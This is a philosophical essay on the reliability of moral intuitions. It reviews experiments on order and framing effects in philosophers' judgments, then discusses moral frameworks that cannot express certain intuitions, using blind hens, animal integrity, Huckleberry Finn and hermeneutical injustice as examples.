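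When the defence became popular, around 2010, almost all the experiments had tested people without philosophical training, mostly American undergraduates. Researchers have since given the same kinds of cases to philosophers. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, distinguishes two possible findings. Philosophers might be masters, whose judgments about cases are generally far better than other people's. Or they might merely be immune, meaning that they judge much as others do but are less swayed by irrelevant factors. Immunity would be enough for the defence, and most of the experiments test for it.

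### The order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave pairs of moral cases to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities, and varied which case came first. One pair included a case like the footbridge, in which someone pushes a man into a trolley's path to save five people, and the switch case, in which a bystander diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. Respondents rated each act on a seven-point scale. In every group, the order changed how many people rated the two acts alike, even though whether pushing the man is as bad as diverting the trolley can't depend on which case a person reads first.

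| Group | Rated the acts alike after reading the switch case first | Rated them alike after reading the footbridge case first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialise or are competent in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order of the scenarios mostly affected judgments about the switch. People who have just condemned the pusher tend to judge the bystander at the switch more harshly, but people who have just excused the bystander seldom excuse the pusher. Other pairs involved a drunk driver who hits either a tree or a girl, and someone who either snatches a drowning person's life preserver or doesn't offer him their own. Across all the pairs, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no evidence that order affected philosophers less than other people.

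They then asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. Among philosophers who had read the switch case first, 62 per cent accepted the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had read the footbridge case first. This is a difficulty for reflective equilibrium, because the order of the cases seems to have shaped both the philosophers' judgments about them and the principle they used to explain those judgments. Order did not affect every principle, however. It changed philosophers' views on a principle about luck but not on one about acts and omissions, while the reverse was true of non-philosophers.

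In a second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effect. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing the case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. Respondents given these instructions took about twice as long as the rest, typically a minute and a half on the first case.

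The delay didn't help. On a scale where 4 means neither good nor bad and 7 means extremely bad, respondents gave the switch case an average of 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second, a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations. The average rating for pushing changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. Philosophers' ratings shifted about as much as other academics', and the study was large enough to detect a small difference between the groups.

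The philosophers' judgements of whether the two acts were alike showed a slightly smaller order effect, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08), and ethics specialists did not show this reduction. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the acts alike when the switch case came first and 56 per cent when it came second, compared with 42 and 52 per cent of the other philosophers. The comparison included only 99 specialists, too few to conclude that specialising makes people more prone to order effects.

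One innocent explanation of such results, proposed by Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, is that a person can learn something from the first case that rightly affects her view of the second. Somebody who has just thought about the man on the footbridge may notice for the first time that the man on the side track hasn't agreed to die either. If that were all, people who had read both cases should give the same answers to later questions, whatever the order. In the 2012 study, philosophers answered the question about double effect after both cases, and their answers still differed with the order. This difference did not recur in 2015, when 59 per cent accepted the doctrine after one order and 62 per cent after the other. But only 66 philosophers in the second study had answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle the matter. We therefore have good evidence that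 order affects philosophers' ratings of these cases, and much weaker evidence that it affects their principles.

Regina Rini found it odd that the philosophers were generating new answers. Peter Singer, for example, doesn't need to work out whether it is consistent to save a drowning child and give nothing to the distant poor, because he has been answering that question for decades. The philosophers whose answers changed with the order of the cases may have been those with no settled view, and they may not be the people who build theories on their intuitions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this by asking respondents whether they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Forty per cent of the philosophers said they had one about trolleys and double effect, and order affected them no less than the others. Rini replied that professionals may be reluctant to call their own opinions unstable. Schwitzgebel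 and Cushman still doubt that order would sway Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote one of the best-known papers on the trolley problem, but they have yet to find a level of expertise at which the effect disappears.

### Wording, point of view and extra options

The 2015 study also used a problem devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some respondents read this description, while others read one that described the same outcomes by how many people would die. A second version of the problem concerned a nuclear accident.

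Seventy-nine per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, and 32 per cent did when they were described in terms of lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 per cent. Philosophers who claimed expertise on this framing effect were no less susceptible to it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts, whose work is largely judging risks, were more susceptible than college students.

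David Mandel has suggested that readers take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make it sensible to answer the two versions differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that philosophers familiar with the problem know the numbers are exact. Another reason for caution is that the two programmes save the same number of people on average. Someone who cares only about that number has no reason to prefer either, so she makes no moral mistake if the wording sways her.

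To test the effect of point of view, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral Intuitions: Are Philosophers Experts?*, asked philosophers and non-philosophers to judge an act that either they themselves or someone else was supposed to perform. Point of view affected both groups about equally, but in opposite directions. In a second study that year, Tobia, Gretchen Chapman and Stich got the same result, and also reported that the smell of disinfectant altered moral judgments in both groups, again in opposite directions. However, a much larger experiment found no effect of point of view in either group, and other researchers have had little success with similar experiments on smells. One might also expect opposite effects in two groups by chance.

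In 2020 Alex Wiegmann, Joachim Horvath and Karina Meyer reported that adding further options to a case changed how readily both philosophers and laypeople would endorse killing one person to save others. Although this looks like an error, an added option can be morally relevant even if nobody ought to take it. Frances Kamm has argued that if a bystander may divert a trolley onto a man and kill him, she may instead push him into its path if that would only break his leg, even though pushing him would be wrong if she could not divert the trolley. So we have to make a moral judgment that an added option is irrelevant before we can call a philosopher biased for responding to it.

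Horvath and Wiegmann ran the widest test so far in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They registered their plan in advance, then compared moral philosophers with an equal number of laypeople on five effects. In one scenario, Carl sees a shark approaching five swimmers. He can draw it away by making a noise, but it will then kill a fisherman swimming in between. Half the participants rated their agreement with the claim that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". The other half rated the same claim with an ending about the fisherman being killed.

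| What the researchers varied | Effect on moral philosophers | Effect on laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the question mentioned those saved or the person killed | None detected | Yes |
| Whether a gamble was about lives saved or deaths | Yes | Yes |
| How people mentally group gains and losses | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Whether the case included a decoy option | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
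| Whether the reader or someone else was the one acting | None detected | None detected |

Across the five scenarios, the wording influenced both groups. It influenced laypeople somewhat more, but the difference was not significant. Horvath and Wiegmann think that moral philosophers have a real advantage in the shark case. The evidence for this is thin, because the laypeople's result there would not remain significant after correction for the five tests, as the researchers conceded when Schwitzgebel asked. They add that even a real advantage would be "cold comfort" for the expertise defence, since no philosopher could have known beforehand which effects she would resist.

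Studies that didn't use trolley cases have found similar results. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, tested people with verified knowledge of the free will debate. Warm, outgoing people were more likely to judge that someone can act freely even if earlier events determined everything he did, and this was as true of the experts as of laypeople. Guido Löhr gave philosophers several versions of Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would supply a lifetime of pleasant illusions. The philosophers answered more consistently than laypeople, but 29 per cent of them contradicted themselves.

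### Steady judgments and correct ones

A philosopher who passed all these tests might still be wrong in her judgments. Someone who thinks every intervention is immoral will give the same answer however the cases are ordered or described, but she will also condemn Anna for taking the cyclist to hospital. Helen may well be just as consistent, since as a utilitarian she will think she should push the man whether or not she has just read about the switch.

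Failing a test is more informative because it limits how reliable a group can be. About half of the philosophers saw each wording, so overall about 56 per cent chose the gamble and 44 per cent the certain rescue. If one of the two disease programmes is better, at most 56 per cent of the philosophers chose correctly, which is little better than tossing a coin. The rule given earlier for combining judgments assigns a judge that reliable a weight of only about 0.2.

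The same figures don't show which group judged better. About 63 per cent of the other academics chose the gamble, compared with 56 per cent of the philosophers, so the other academics did better if the gamble is the better programme, and the philosophers did better if the certain rescue is. No study in this field has an agreed set of correct answers, so researchers can measure how much a judgment shifts but not how often it is correct.

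Horvath tries to test for mastery without an answer key, on the assumption that a master should at least judge very differently from a novice. In chess, a master rated 2400 loses to an average club player about once in 175 games. But he and Wiegmann found significant differences between moral philosophers and laypeople in only two of their five cases, and some of the groups' averages were very close. Horvath concludes that mastery of this kind is a myth in philosophy. The test is fair only for hard cases, where there is plenty of room to do better than a layperson. In an easy case, a moral master would agree with nearly everyone, for example that Anna should help the cyclist.

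We can also learn little from the experiments about the real, familiar conflicts to which Rawls confined his 1951 procedure. Some experimental philosophers now limit their doubts to far-fetched cases, partly to avoid casting doubt on everyday judgment. A minute and a half of reflection is also very little for a method that Rawls thought nobody could complete. The experiments do show that philosophers shouldn't assume their first answers to invented cases are steadier than a layperson's. They also suggest considering which judgment is being made as well as who is making it, since almost everyone was firmer about pushing than about the switch.

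### Mathematicians, physicists and moral philosophers

Defenders of philosophers' intuitions can accept some of these results and still insist that long practice improves intuitions, as it does in other fields. Kirk Ludwig observed that most people's bad intuitions about the sizes of infinite series are no reason to distrust a mathematician's.

Jesper Ryberg argued in 2013 that morality is unlike mathematics. Novices have hardly any intuitions about a difficult proof or chess position, which suggests that experts' intuitions come from their training. But people who have never studied philosophy have strong and immediate intuitions about moral cases, so a philosopher's intuitions about them probably don't come from her training. Ryberg also held that experience makes people experts only where they can check their performance against something other than their intuition. Mathematicians can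 check whether a proof is valid, and chess players find out whether they won, but a moral philosopher who rejects a theory because it has an unacceptable implication never finds out whether that implication was true.

In *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, Rini replies that Ryberg chose his comparisons too narrowly. Ordinary people readily say how a falling object will move, what illness they have and whether a defendant is guilty, yet there are experts in physics, medicine and law. This seems a good answer to his first argument. Against the second, she points out that philosophers do check a moral intuition against their other intuitions and their principles, which is what reflective equilibrium is. She thinks physicists, doctors and lawyers also judge a claim by how well it fits with others.

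That reply is less convincing. A doctor who is wrong about a drug may see her patient die, however well her belief fit with her other beliefs. Rini mentions such checks in a note, and answers only that they may depend partly on theory. Lawyers can learn from the courts whether they were right, because court decisions partly determine what the law is. More importantly, we can't use reflective equilibrium to certify the judges whose judgments we are about to put into it, since Helen's intuitions and a Kantian's opposite ones may each fit together perfectly.

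Rini is open about her defensive aim, which is to show that critics can't infer that philosophers are unreliable merely because laypeople are. Timothy Williamson similarly put the burden of proof on people who want to change an established method. But anyone who proposes to give philosophers' judgments extra weight is making a positive claim, and so has the burden of proof too. An analogy with physicists doesn't meet that burden, and the experiments on order and wording make it harder to meet.

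Egler and Ross (2020), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, think both sides of the debate over philosophers' intuitions have been asking too general a question. Philosophers do several different things and may be experts at only some of them, so researchers should test each kind of expertise separately. Egler and Ross expect neither a complete defence nor a complete rejection of philosophers' intuitions, and argue that existing experiments already support the defence in one instance.

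Studies have found that philosophers tend to have the skills of Mintz-Woo's weak expert. In their study of philosophers' temperament, Livengood and colleagues found that philosophers do unusually well on short arithmetic problems with a tempting wrong answer. Deanna Kuhn found that philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and others at assessing arguments and evidence. In a recent study of six thought experiments about knowledge and similar topics, philosophers differed from laypeople in how they interpreted the stories, for example in judging which features were relevant, but their verdicts differed significantly in only three of the six. These skills may not all come from studying philosophy, since people who reason well may be more likely to take it up. In one experiment, a forty-hour course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on a standard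 reasoning task.

### How ethics professors behave

In a 2014 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found no issue on which ethics professors behaved unequivocally better than both other philosophers and professors of other subjects. They surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors outside philosophy in the United States about voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, giving to charity, answering students' emails and several other matters. For some of these, they could check the answers against records or observed behaviour. The ethicists did hold stricter views on some questions. For example, 60 per cent thought it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy.

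Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. The ethicists again behaved no better on the great majority of issues. The exception was meat, on which the ethicists held stricter views and which they reported eating less.

These findings count against the idea that studying ethics turns people into what Julia Driver calls expert practitioners. They are much weaker evidence about whether it makes them expert judges, since an ethicist who eats meat may still be right that she shouldn't. The researchers also had to rely on common opinion to decide moral questions, such as whether a professor who never votes is behaving badly. If ethicists had discovered that some ordinary duty was not a duty, the researchers would have counted their neglect of it against them.

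### Physicians who object

There is less evidence about practitioners, the people whom the proposals of van Thiel, van Delden and Musschenga concern. The best-known survey is a 2007 one by Farr Curlin and colleagues, which Musschenga cites. They wrote to a random sample of 2,000 practising American physicians and received 1,144 replies. They mainly asked what a doctor owes a patient who requests a legal procedure that the doctor thinks is wrong.

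Eighty-six per cent of respondents thought the doctor must present all the options to such a patient, and 71 per cent thought she must refer the patient to a colleague with no objection. They were more divided over the practices themselves. About 17 per cent objected to sedating dying patients into unconsciousness, 42 per cent to prescribing contraceptives to adolescents without their parents' approval, and 52 per cent to abortion after failed contraception. Religious doctors, male doctors and doctors with objections of their own were less likely to accept the duties to inform and refer, with odds between 0.3 and 0.5 times those of their colleagues. For example, if 90 per cent of one group accepted a duty, an odds ratio of 0.3 would mean that about 73 per cent of the other group did.

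All these doctors had medical training and experience with patients. If those alone led doctors to the right view of what they owe a patient, we would not expect their answers to vary so much with religion, which most of them presumably acquired outside medicine. The religious doctors aren't necessarily the ones who are mistaken, since their faith may help them notice something that others miss, or their colleagues' secular outlook may distort judgment too. But a survey of practitioners' intuitions partly measures who has joined the profession. An ethicist who asked the staff of a Catholic hospital whether the man with lung cancer may be sedated could get a different answer from one who asked equally experienced staff at another hospital. And if the members of each staff are following a shared teaching or code, their answers are less independent than their number suggests.

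The survey is also a limited test of expertise because it asked doctors about their duties in general terms, not about patients they had treated, and had no comparison group of laypeople. None of the experiments described here gave clinicians and briefed laypeople the same medical cases, such as the patient who won't tell his sister about her risk, and then varied the order or wording. Such an experiment would still have no agreed correct answers to score judgments against, but it could show whether years of seeing patients make judgments about patients steadier. Years of reading about trolley problems do not seem to have had that effect on judgments about those problems.

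## Intuitions that an accepted moral framework cannot express

In the experiments on order and wording, people could all answer in the terms the researchers supplied, by rating an act on a scale or choosing between two programmes. Outside such experiments, a person may be sure that something is wrong but unable to say why in the terms the people around her use to discuss it. Training doesn't protect anyone from this and may even make it worse, because learning a practice includes learning what its members argue about and what they take for granted.

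### Theories for a single practice

A local ethical theory is an ordered set of principles for one practice, such as medicine or animal experimentation. Musschenga (2005), in *Empirical Ethics, Context-Sensitivity, and Contextualism*, gives an example of how people build one, in which one principle forbids experiments on animals and another requires people to do everything they can to save human life. The two conflict when someone wants to test a drug. An ethicist can remove the conflict by making the first principle more specific, so that researchers may use animals to test drugs or treatments only when they have no alternative.

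Much of practical ethics works at this level because people need answers before philosophers have agreed on a general theory. A committee that reviews experiments has to decide this month's applications, and its utilitarian and Kantian members may accept the more specific principle for different reasons. Musschenga expects local theories to be less abstract and general than those of Kant or Mill. Following Martha Nussbaum, he also thinks a theory differs from a list of rules because it explains what the rules are for, which helps people see when an exception would serve that purpose better.

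A local theory usually rests on an accepted framework, which is the set of values, concepts and rules that people in a practice or society take for granted when they argue about a moral question. Christen and Alfano's *A Research Program for Empirically Informed Ethics* describes a similar "normative frame" in which words like "good" and "wrong" get their moral meaning. The frame guides what people think and feel, but their thoughts and feelings can also expand it or change what its terms mean. Much of an accepted framework is unwritten. The committee's members may argue about whether a drug trial has an alternative and never ask whether anyone should breed mice for laboratories.

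People who write local theories have a practical reason to stay close to the accepted framework. Musschenga reports that the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher advises those who write rules to stress continuity with traditional moral beliefs, because rules guide people only if they are accepted. This is sensible if the aim is to get nurses or researchers to follow a rule, but a theory written this way will tend to leave out whatever the framework leaves out.

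### Three kinds of conflict

Sometimes a person disagrees with a framework's verdict, but the framework already has the concept she needs. Suppose an inspector thinks the hens in a certain type of cage suffer badly, while the cage is acceptable under the industry's code of practice. The code already counts suffering, so the dispute is only about how much the hens suffer, or how much suffering is too much. She can show the industry the injuries and ask it to reconsider, and reflective equilibrium is well suited to this kind of dispute.

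In other cases the framework lacks the concept needed to express an intuition. Suppose a patient in the hospital where every doctor hides cancer diagnoses learns that she has cancer. She feels wronged, although the doctors treated her illness well and spared her some distress. If everyone in the hospital discusses medicine in terms of benefit and harm, she will struggle to say what the doctors did wrong. The concept of self-determination would let her say it. Musschenga points out that this concept already existed in other parts of social life, so medical ethics did not get it from philosophical theorising.

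A framework may also contain the right concept but not apply it to the individuals the intuition is about, because it gives them no moral standing, meaning that their interests do not count for their own sake. Musschenga imagines someone who reasons by analogy that slaughtering animals is no different from murdering humans. Everyone understands the concept of murder, and this person only applies it more widely, but Musschenga expects few people would accept the judgment.

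It can be hard to tell which kind of conflict one faces, and the answer may depend on facts nobody has checked.

### Hens bred to be blind

Hens in crowded egg farms often peck one another, sometimes to death. An experiment in the 1980s suggested that genetically blind hens fared better than sighted ones, so a farmer might breed a blind flock for the hens' own good. Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues (2014), in *The Blind Hens' Challenge*, observe that many people find this idea repellent. Yet anyone who thinks that only welfare matters in how we treat animals seems committed to approving of it if the hens' welfare improves.

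Whether welfare improves depends partly on what welfare is. *A Scientific Conception of Animal Welfare that Reflects Ethical Concerns* (Fraser, Weary and colleagues, 1997) describes two dog owners who meet on a walk. One dog sees the vet regularly, eats low-fat food and stays on a leash. The other has burrs in its coat and has never worn a collar, and its owner's two previous dogs were killed by cars. Each owner feels sorry for the other's dog. The paper argues that measurement alone can't settle such a disagreement, because any conception of welfare involves a view of what is better or worse for animals. If scientists choose too narrow a conception, their research may miss the concerns that led the public to ask for it.

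Fraser and colleagues identify three such concerns: that animals should feel well, function well, and lead natural lives. Piglets naturally huddle when they are cold and call out in distress when they lose their littermates, but nobody thinks a farmer should make them cold and lonely so that they can do these things. The paper therefore suggests that an animal's nature consists of the adaptations it has from its evolutionary history, perhaps as modified by domestication and its own experience, and the genetic instructions that guide its normal development. A pig lives according to its nature if it can huddle when it needs to and develops as pigs normally do.

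Suppose the farmer succeeds, and a blind hen lives in the shed with fewer injuries and less fear than a sighted one. The parts of the framework apply to her in different ways.

| Part of the framework | What matters | The contented blind hen |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | Freedom from prolonged or intense pain and fear, and the experience of normal pleasures | She is better off, unless she misses out on pleasures that outweigh the gain. |
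| Functioning | Health, growth, and bodily and behavioural systems that work normally | She has fewer injuries, but her eyes don't work. |
| Natural living, as the use of an animal's own adaptations | Being able to do what she is adapted to do when she needs to | She has no sight to use, so the shed doesn't prevent her from using it. |
| Natural living, as normal development | Developing as members of her species normally do | She is worse off, because hens normally develop sight. |

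Under two parts of the framework, her blindness is therefore a defect, but only one that fewer injuries might outweigh. People who say that breeding her is wrong don't seem to mean this. They are more likely to object that the farmer should have changed the shed instead of altering the bird to suit it.

The framework has difficulty with this objection because Fraser and colleagues trace welfare problems to a mismatch between an animal's adaptations and its surroundings. For example, a calf that drinks from a bucket gets enough milk but may still have a strong, frustrated desire to suck. A farmer could remove the mismatch either by letting the calf suck or by breeding calves without that desire, and nothing in the idea of a mismatch favours one over the other.

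The farmer also hasn't made any hen worse off. He didn't take away any bird's sight, and a sighted flock would have consisted of different birds. Someone who objects to the breeding therefore can't say that any of these hens would otherwise have had a better life.

People disagree about whether natural living matters in itself. According to *Understanding the multiple conceptions of animal welfare*, Bracke and Hopster value natural behaviour because it is pleasant and helps animals function, while some advocates seem to think that a natural life is good for an animal regardless of how it feels to the animal. On Bracke and Hopster's view, the last two rows of the table add nothing to the first two, and the case against breeding the blind hen becomes weaker still.

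Fraser and colleagues acknowledge reasons besides welfare to care how people treat animals, such as protecting a rare butterfly or preventing children from becoming cruel. They set these aside because they are not about the animal's own quality of life. The objection to blind hens might be another such reason, if it is really about the farmer's character. The framework fails to express the intuition only when a regulator or an ethics committee treats welfare as the only consideration.

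The facts may also be less favourable to the farmer than the example assumes. Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011) found that blind chicks pecked less at their surroundings and stayed less with the group than sighted chicks, and that they pecked at the air and walked in circles. The blind chicks also weighed less at two, four and six weeks, although isolation seemed to distress them less. The researchers concluded that blindness probably harms a chick's welfare. They did not test whether blindness would protect adult hens from enough pecking to outweigh this harm, but the result weakens the assumption that blind birds are better off. Sandøe and colleagues likewise argue that people who care only about welfare have reasons to be concerned about blind hens.

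Someone who finds the breeding repellent might therefore be responding to the hens' welfare. If so, her conflict is like the inspector's, and the framework can express it. She can test this by imagining a blind flock that eats well, never walks in circles and shows every sign of contentment. If she would still object, she needs a concept that the welfare framework doesn't have.

### Animal integrity

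Bart Rutgers and Robert Heeger proposed such a concept in 1999. In their sense, an animal has integrity if it is whole and complete, has the balance characteristic of its species, and can maintain itself in an environment that suits its species. They held that people who recognise an animal's inherent worth should respect its integrity as well as its welfare. The blind hen lacks integrity even though she is content in the shed, because she is missing a capacity that belongs to a complete hen and would struggle to find food or avoid a fox outdoors.

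The concept turns a feeling of repugnance into a claim that other people can examine. Anyone who says that the breeding violates the hen's integrity can explain what the violation consists of, and has to accept what the claim implies about other animals. For example, it appears to count against breeding cattle without horns, though this spares calves a painful operation and few people object to it. It may also count against ordinary laying hens, which farmers have bred to lay far more eggs than their wild ancestors did. Holtug, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, treats a species-integrity view as one of four main accounts of what people owe to animals, alongside utilitarianism, animal rights and a view centred on the person who acts. But Sandøe and colleagues argue that related appeals to an animal's rights or its *telos* (its inherent nature) deal with the blind hens no more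 convincingly than appeals to welfare do.

Critics have made a similar complaint about frameworks that base moral consideration on an individual's capacities, such as the ability to suffer. *An Alternative to the Orthodoxy in Animal Ethics* (Monsó and Grimm, 2019) discusses an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond. Most people think it would be all right to eat a cow killed by lightning, but find it unthinkable to eat a human being killed the same way. Neither body can suffer or want anything, so a theory based on individual capacities can't explain the difference. Diamond thought a defender of such a theory would have to attribute the reaction to squeamishness, whereas she held that part of what people understand by "human being" is that it is not something to eat.

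Monsó and Grimm reply that the complaint applies to fewer theories than it seems to. A theory can hold that treatment should depend on an individual's characteristics without limiting those characteristics to capacities, since being someone's mother is a characteristic too. Diamond's example therefore counts mainly against theories on which only pleasure, pain or the satisfaction of preferences matters. The same caution applies to the hens, since a framework can seem to lack a concept when its defenders have merely interpreted it too narrowly.

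### Huckleberry Finn

The accepted framework already recognises that the hens matter. Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, has a different problem. He is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery, when his conscience begins to trouble him. By everything he has learned, Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm, and helping Jim escape is stealing from her. Huck is shocked that Jim hopes to get his children out of slavery, because they belong to a man Huck doesn't even know. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe to do it. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. When two armed men stop the canoe and ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck says he is white. He then feels that he has done wrong, and concludes that he was too weak to do right.

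Huck has the concepts he needs, including theft, harm and friendship, but in the morality he accepts, Jim's wish to be free doesn't count against Miss Watson's claim to own him.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed the episode in 1974 as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He observed that all the reasons Huck can think of favour turning Jim in. Huck has only a feeling against it, which Bennett did not count as a moral judgment. Huck still thinks the morality he grew up with is right and that he can't live up to it.

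Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves more credit for what he does. On her reading, he has spent days listening to Jim's hopes and fears, and has come to see him as a person like himself without ever putting it that way. When the moment comes, he can't bring himself to betray Jim because of what he has noticed. He is therefore responding to a good moral reason, even though he doesn't believe it is one.

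The disagreement affects whether reflective equilibrium has anything to work on in Huck's case. The method starts from judgments, and Huck's only judgment about helping Jim is that it is wrong. If Bennett is right, Huck's sympathy is a feeling that might prompt him to re-examine his principles, but it is not yet a judgment that his principles must fit. If Arpaly is right, Huck has noticed something important about Jim that he could have expressed as a judgment if he had grown up among people who thought Jim mattered. In that case, the judgments Huck is willing to state leave out the best of his moral thinking.

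### When few people share the feeling

Huck has no one to talk to about his feelings except Jim. In 1989 the philosopher Alison Jaggar described a similar isolation among people who have what she called "outlaw emotions", which conflict with prevailing values. For example, a woman feels uneasy or afraid when male colleagues make sexual jokes that everyone says should flatter her. If she is the only one who reacts this way, she may not know what to call the feeling, and may decide that she is a prude or that there is something wrong with her. If she finds that other women feel the same, they can begin to ask why the jokes frighten them. Jaggar thought such feelings are often the first sign that an accepted description of a situation is wrong, and that they are especially common among people who suffer a great deal under existing arrangements.

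The case of Carmita Wood, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker retold in 2007, shows how having no name for an experience can harm someone. Wood worked in an office at Cornell University in the 1970s, where a professor kept touching her and pressing himself against her. She became ill from the strain, asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and resigned. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to give a reason for leaving. She didn't know how to describe what had happened, so she wrote that her reasons were personal, and her claim was refused. Other women at Cornell had similar stories. They met to plan a campaign, considered phrases such as "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", and settled on "sexual harassment".

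Fricker calls Wood's disadvantage a hermeneutical injustice: a society lacks a concept partly because the people who need it have had little influence on which concepts the society shares. Wood, the professor and the officials all lacked the concept, but only Wood needed it. The critics of blind hens also lacked a word, but they were not disadvantaged in this way.

Cheshire Calhoun, also writing in 1989, distinguished normal from abnormal moral contexts. In a normal context, nearly everyone can tell which acts are wrong, and a person who can't has made a mistake of her own. In an abnormal context, only a small group has come to know that a practice is wrong. Her main example was feminists who criticised everyday habits of speech and behaviour, but she thought that specialists such as bioethicists could be in the same position. She mainly asked whether people who don't yet know better deserve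 reproach. But if she is right that abnormal contexts occur, a large majority in a survey of ordinary opinion taken during one will be wrong, and the few who are right will seem eccentric.

### How these intuitions drop out

Narrow reflective equilibrium allows only small corrections, and an intuition that fits nothing else is usually the easiest thing to correct. Suppose an ethicist lists twenty of her judgments about how people should treat animals. Nineteen fit the principle that a new way of breeding or keeping animals is acceptable if the animals will have better lives than the ones they replace. The twentieth is that breeding blind hens would be wrong even if their lives were better.

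She tries adding a second principle, that nobody should breed animals without a feature that is normal for their species. It accounts for her judgment about the hens, but it contradicts one of the other nineteen, that it is fine to breed cattle without horns. She still has one judgment that doesn't fit, and now needs two principles instead of one. She could make an exception for horns, but its only purpose would be to save a single judgment. The smallest correction is to give up her judgment about the hens, so she does, and her outlook is consistent again.

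She might still keep the judgment because she is confident in it. Musschenga, following DePaul, notes that how a person revises her views depends on how firmly she holds each one and how it is connected to the others. But an intuition that the framework can't express tends to have few connections, since she can't say what it follows from or what else it implies. Even if she is as sure about the hens as Anna was about the cyclist, she can say much less to defend her judgment.

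Many such intuitions would never reach the list. Rawls discarded judgments that people make when they are hesitant or upset, and Huck is both hesitant and upset. People also tend to drop a judgment once they find a discreditable explanation for it, and they can usually find one in an accepted framework. Jaggar's woman suspects that she is a prude, and Diamond's opponents attribute the reaction to eating the dead to squeamishness. Huck blames his failure to betray Jim on his bad upbringing. If he applied Cloos's filter, he would distrust judgments that come from such an upbringing, but his upbringing is what left him unable to betray Jim.

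When researchers collect other people's judgments, their questions can have the same effect. Van Thiel and van Delden developed four views of patient autonomy from interpretations in the ethical literature, and asked nurses and doctors in nursing homes which ones they would prefer for their own institution. Musschenga reports that the answers did not correlate with the approach the staff chose when they read descriptions of particular cases. The staff may have been inconsistent, or some of them may have cared about something that none of the four views captured and that affected their judgments only when they had a particular resident in mind. Musschenga also asks why the researchers interviewed only nurses and doctors, and not residents' families or the general public.

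Rawls's 1951 procedure offered some protection against a framework like the one Huck grew up with, because a slaveholder who never considered what Jim wanted would not have qualified as a competent judge. But the procedure also required competent judges to agree, which works against a lone reformer. Suppose one doctor, in a profession that has always hidden cancer diagnoses, comes to believe that this wrongs the patients. She is well informed, fair-minded and certain, but no principle has to fit her verdict because no other competent judge has agreed with her. Her colleagues have agreed on the opposite verdict for generations, so theirs may well count. At best, her dissent breaks the agreement, and then neither verdict counts and the procedure has no data on the question.

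She could still change the outcome at a later stage, because Rawls allowed a principle to overturn judgments that competent people had shared. If she proposes that patients are entitled to know what is wrong with them, her colleagues may come to think that they were at fault. But she has to find the principle first. Another doctor may leave each patient's bedside feeling only that she has done something shabby, with no principle yet to propose to her colleagues.

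## Whether to reject, keep or build on such an intuition

A doctor who hides diagnoses from her patients, and feels that she has done something shabby but can't yet say what, could respond in four ways. She could reject the feeling as squeamishness and go on hiding diagnoses. She could add a concept to the framework her colleagues accept, as Rutgers and Heeger did when they applied the concept of integrity to animals. She could replace the framework if she comes to think that doctors have misunderstood what they owe patients. Or she could keep her judgment as one of Rawls's provisional fixed points and go on looking for the principle behind it.

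Peter Singer argues for rejecting many common intuitions. Michael DePaul and Elizabeth Anderson describe how people come to replace a framework, and the bioethicist Leon Kass defends keeping some intuitions that nobody can fully justify. None of these responses suits every case. Huck would have been wrong to reject his sympathy for Jim, and people who once found interracial marriage repulsive were wrong to trust that reaction.

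### Explaining an intuition away

Singer's argument, published in 2005, concerns the footbridge.

1. Most people condemn pushing the man but accept diverting the trolley, because the thought of pushing someone to his death arouses a strong, immediate emotion and the thought of throwing a switch does not.
2. People have this emotion because their ancestors lived in small groups, where all violence happened at close range.
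3. It makes no moral difference whether a way of killing has been possible for a million years or only for two hundred.
4. So people's different reactions give us no reason to think that the two acts differ morally.

Singer concluded that philosophers should stop looking for a principle that separates the cases. He also saw little point in building a moral theory to match judgments that evolution has shaped in this way.

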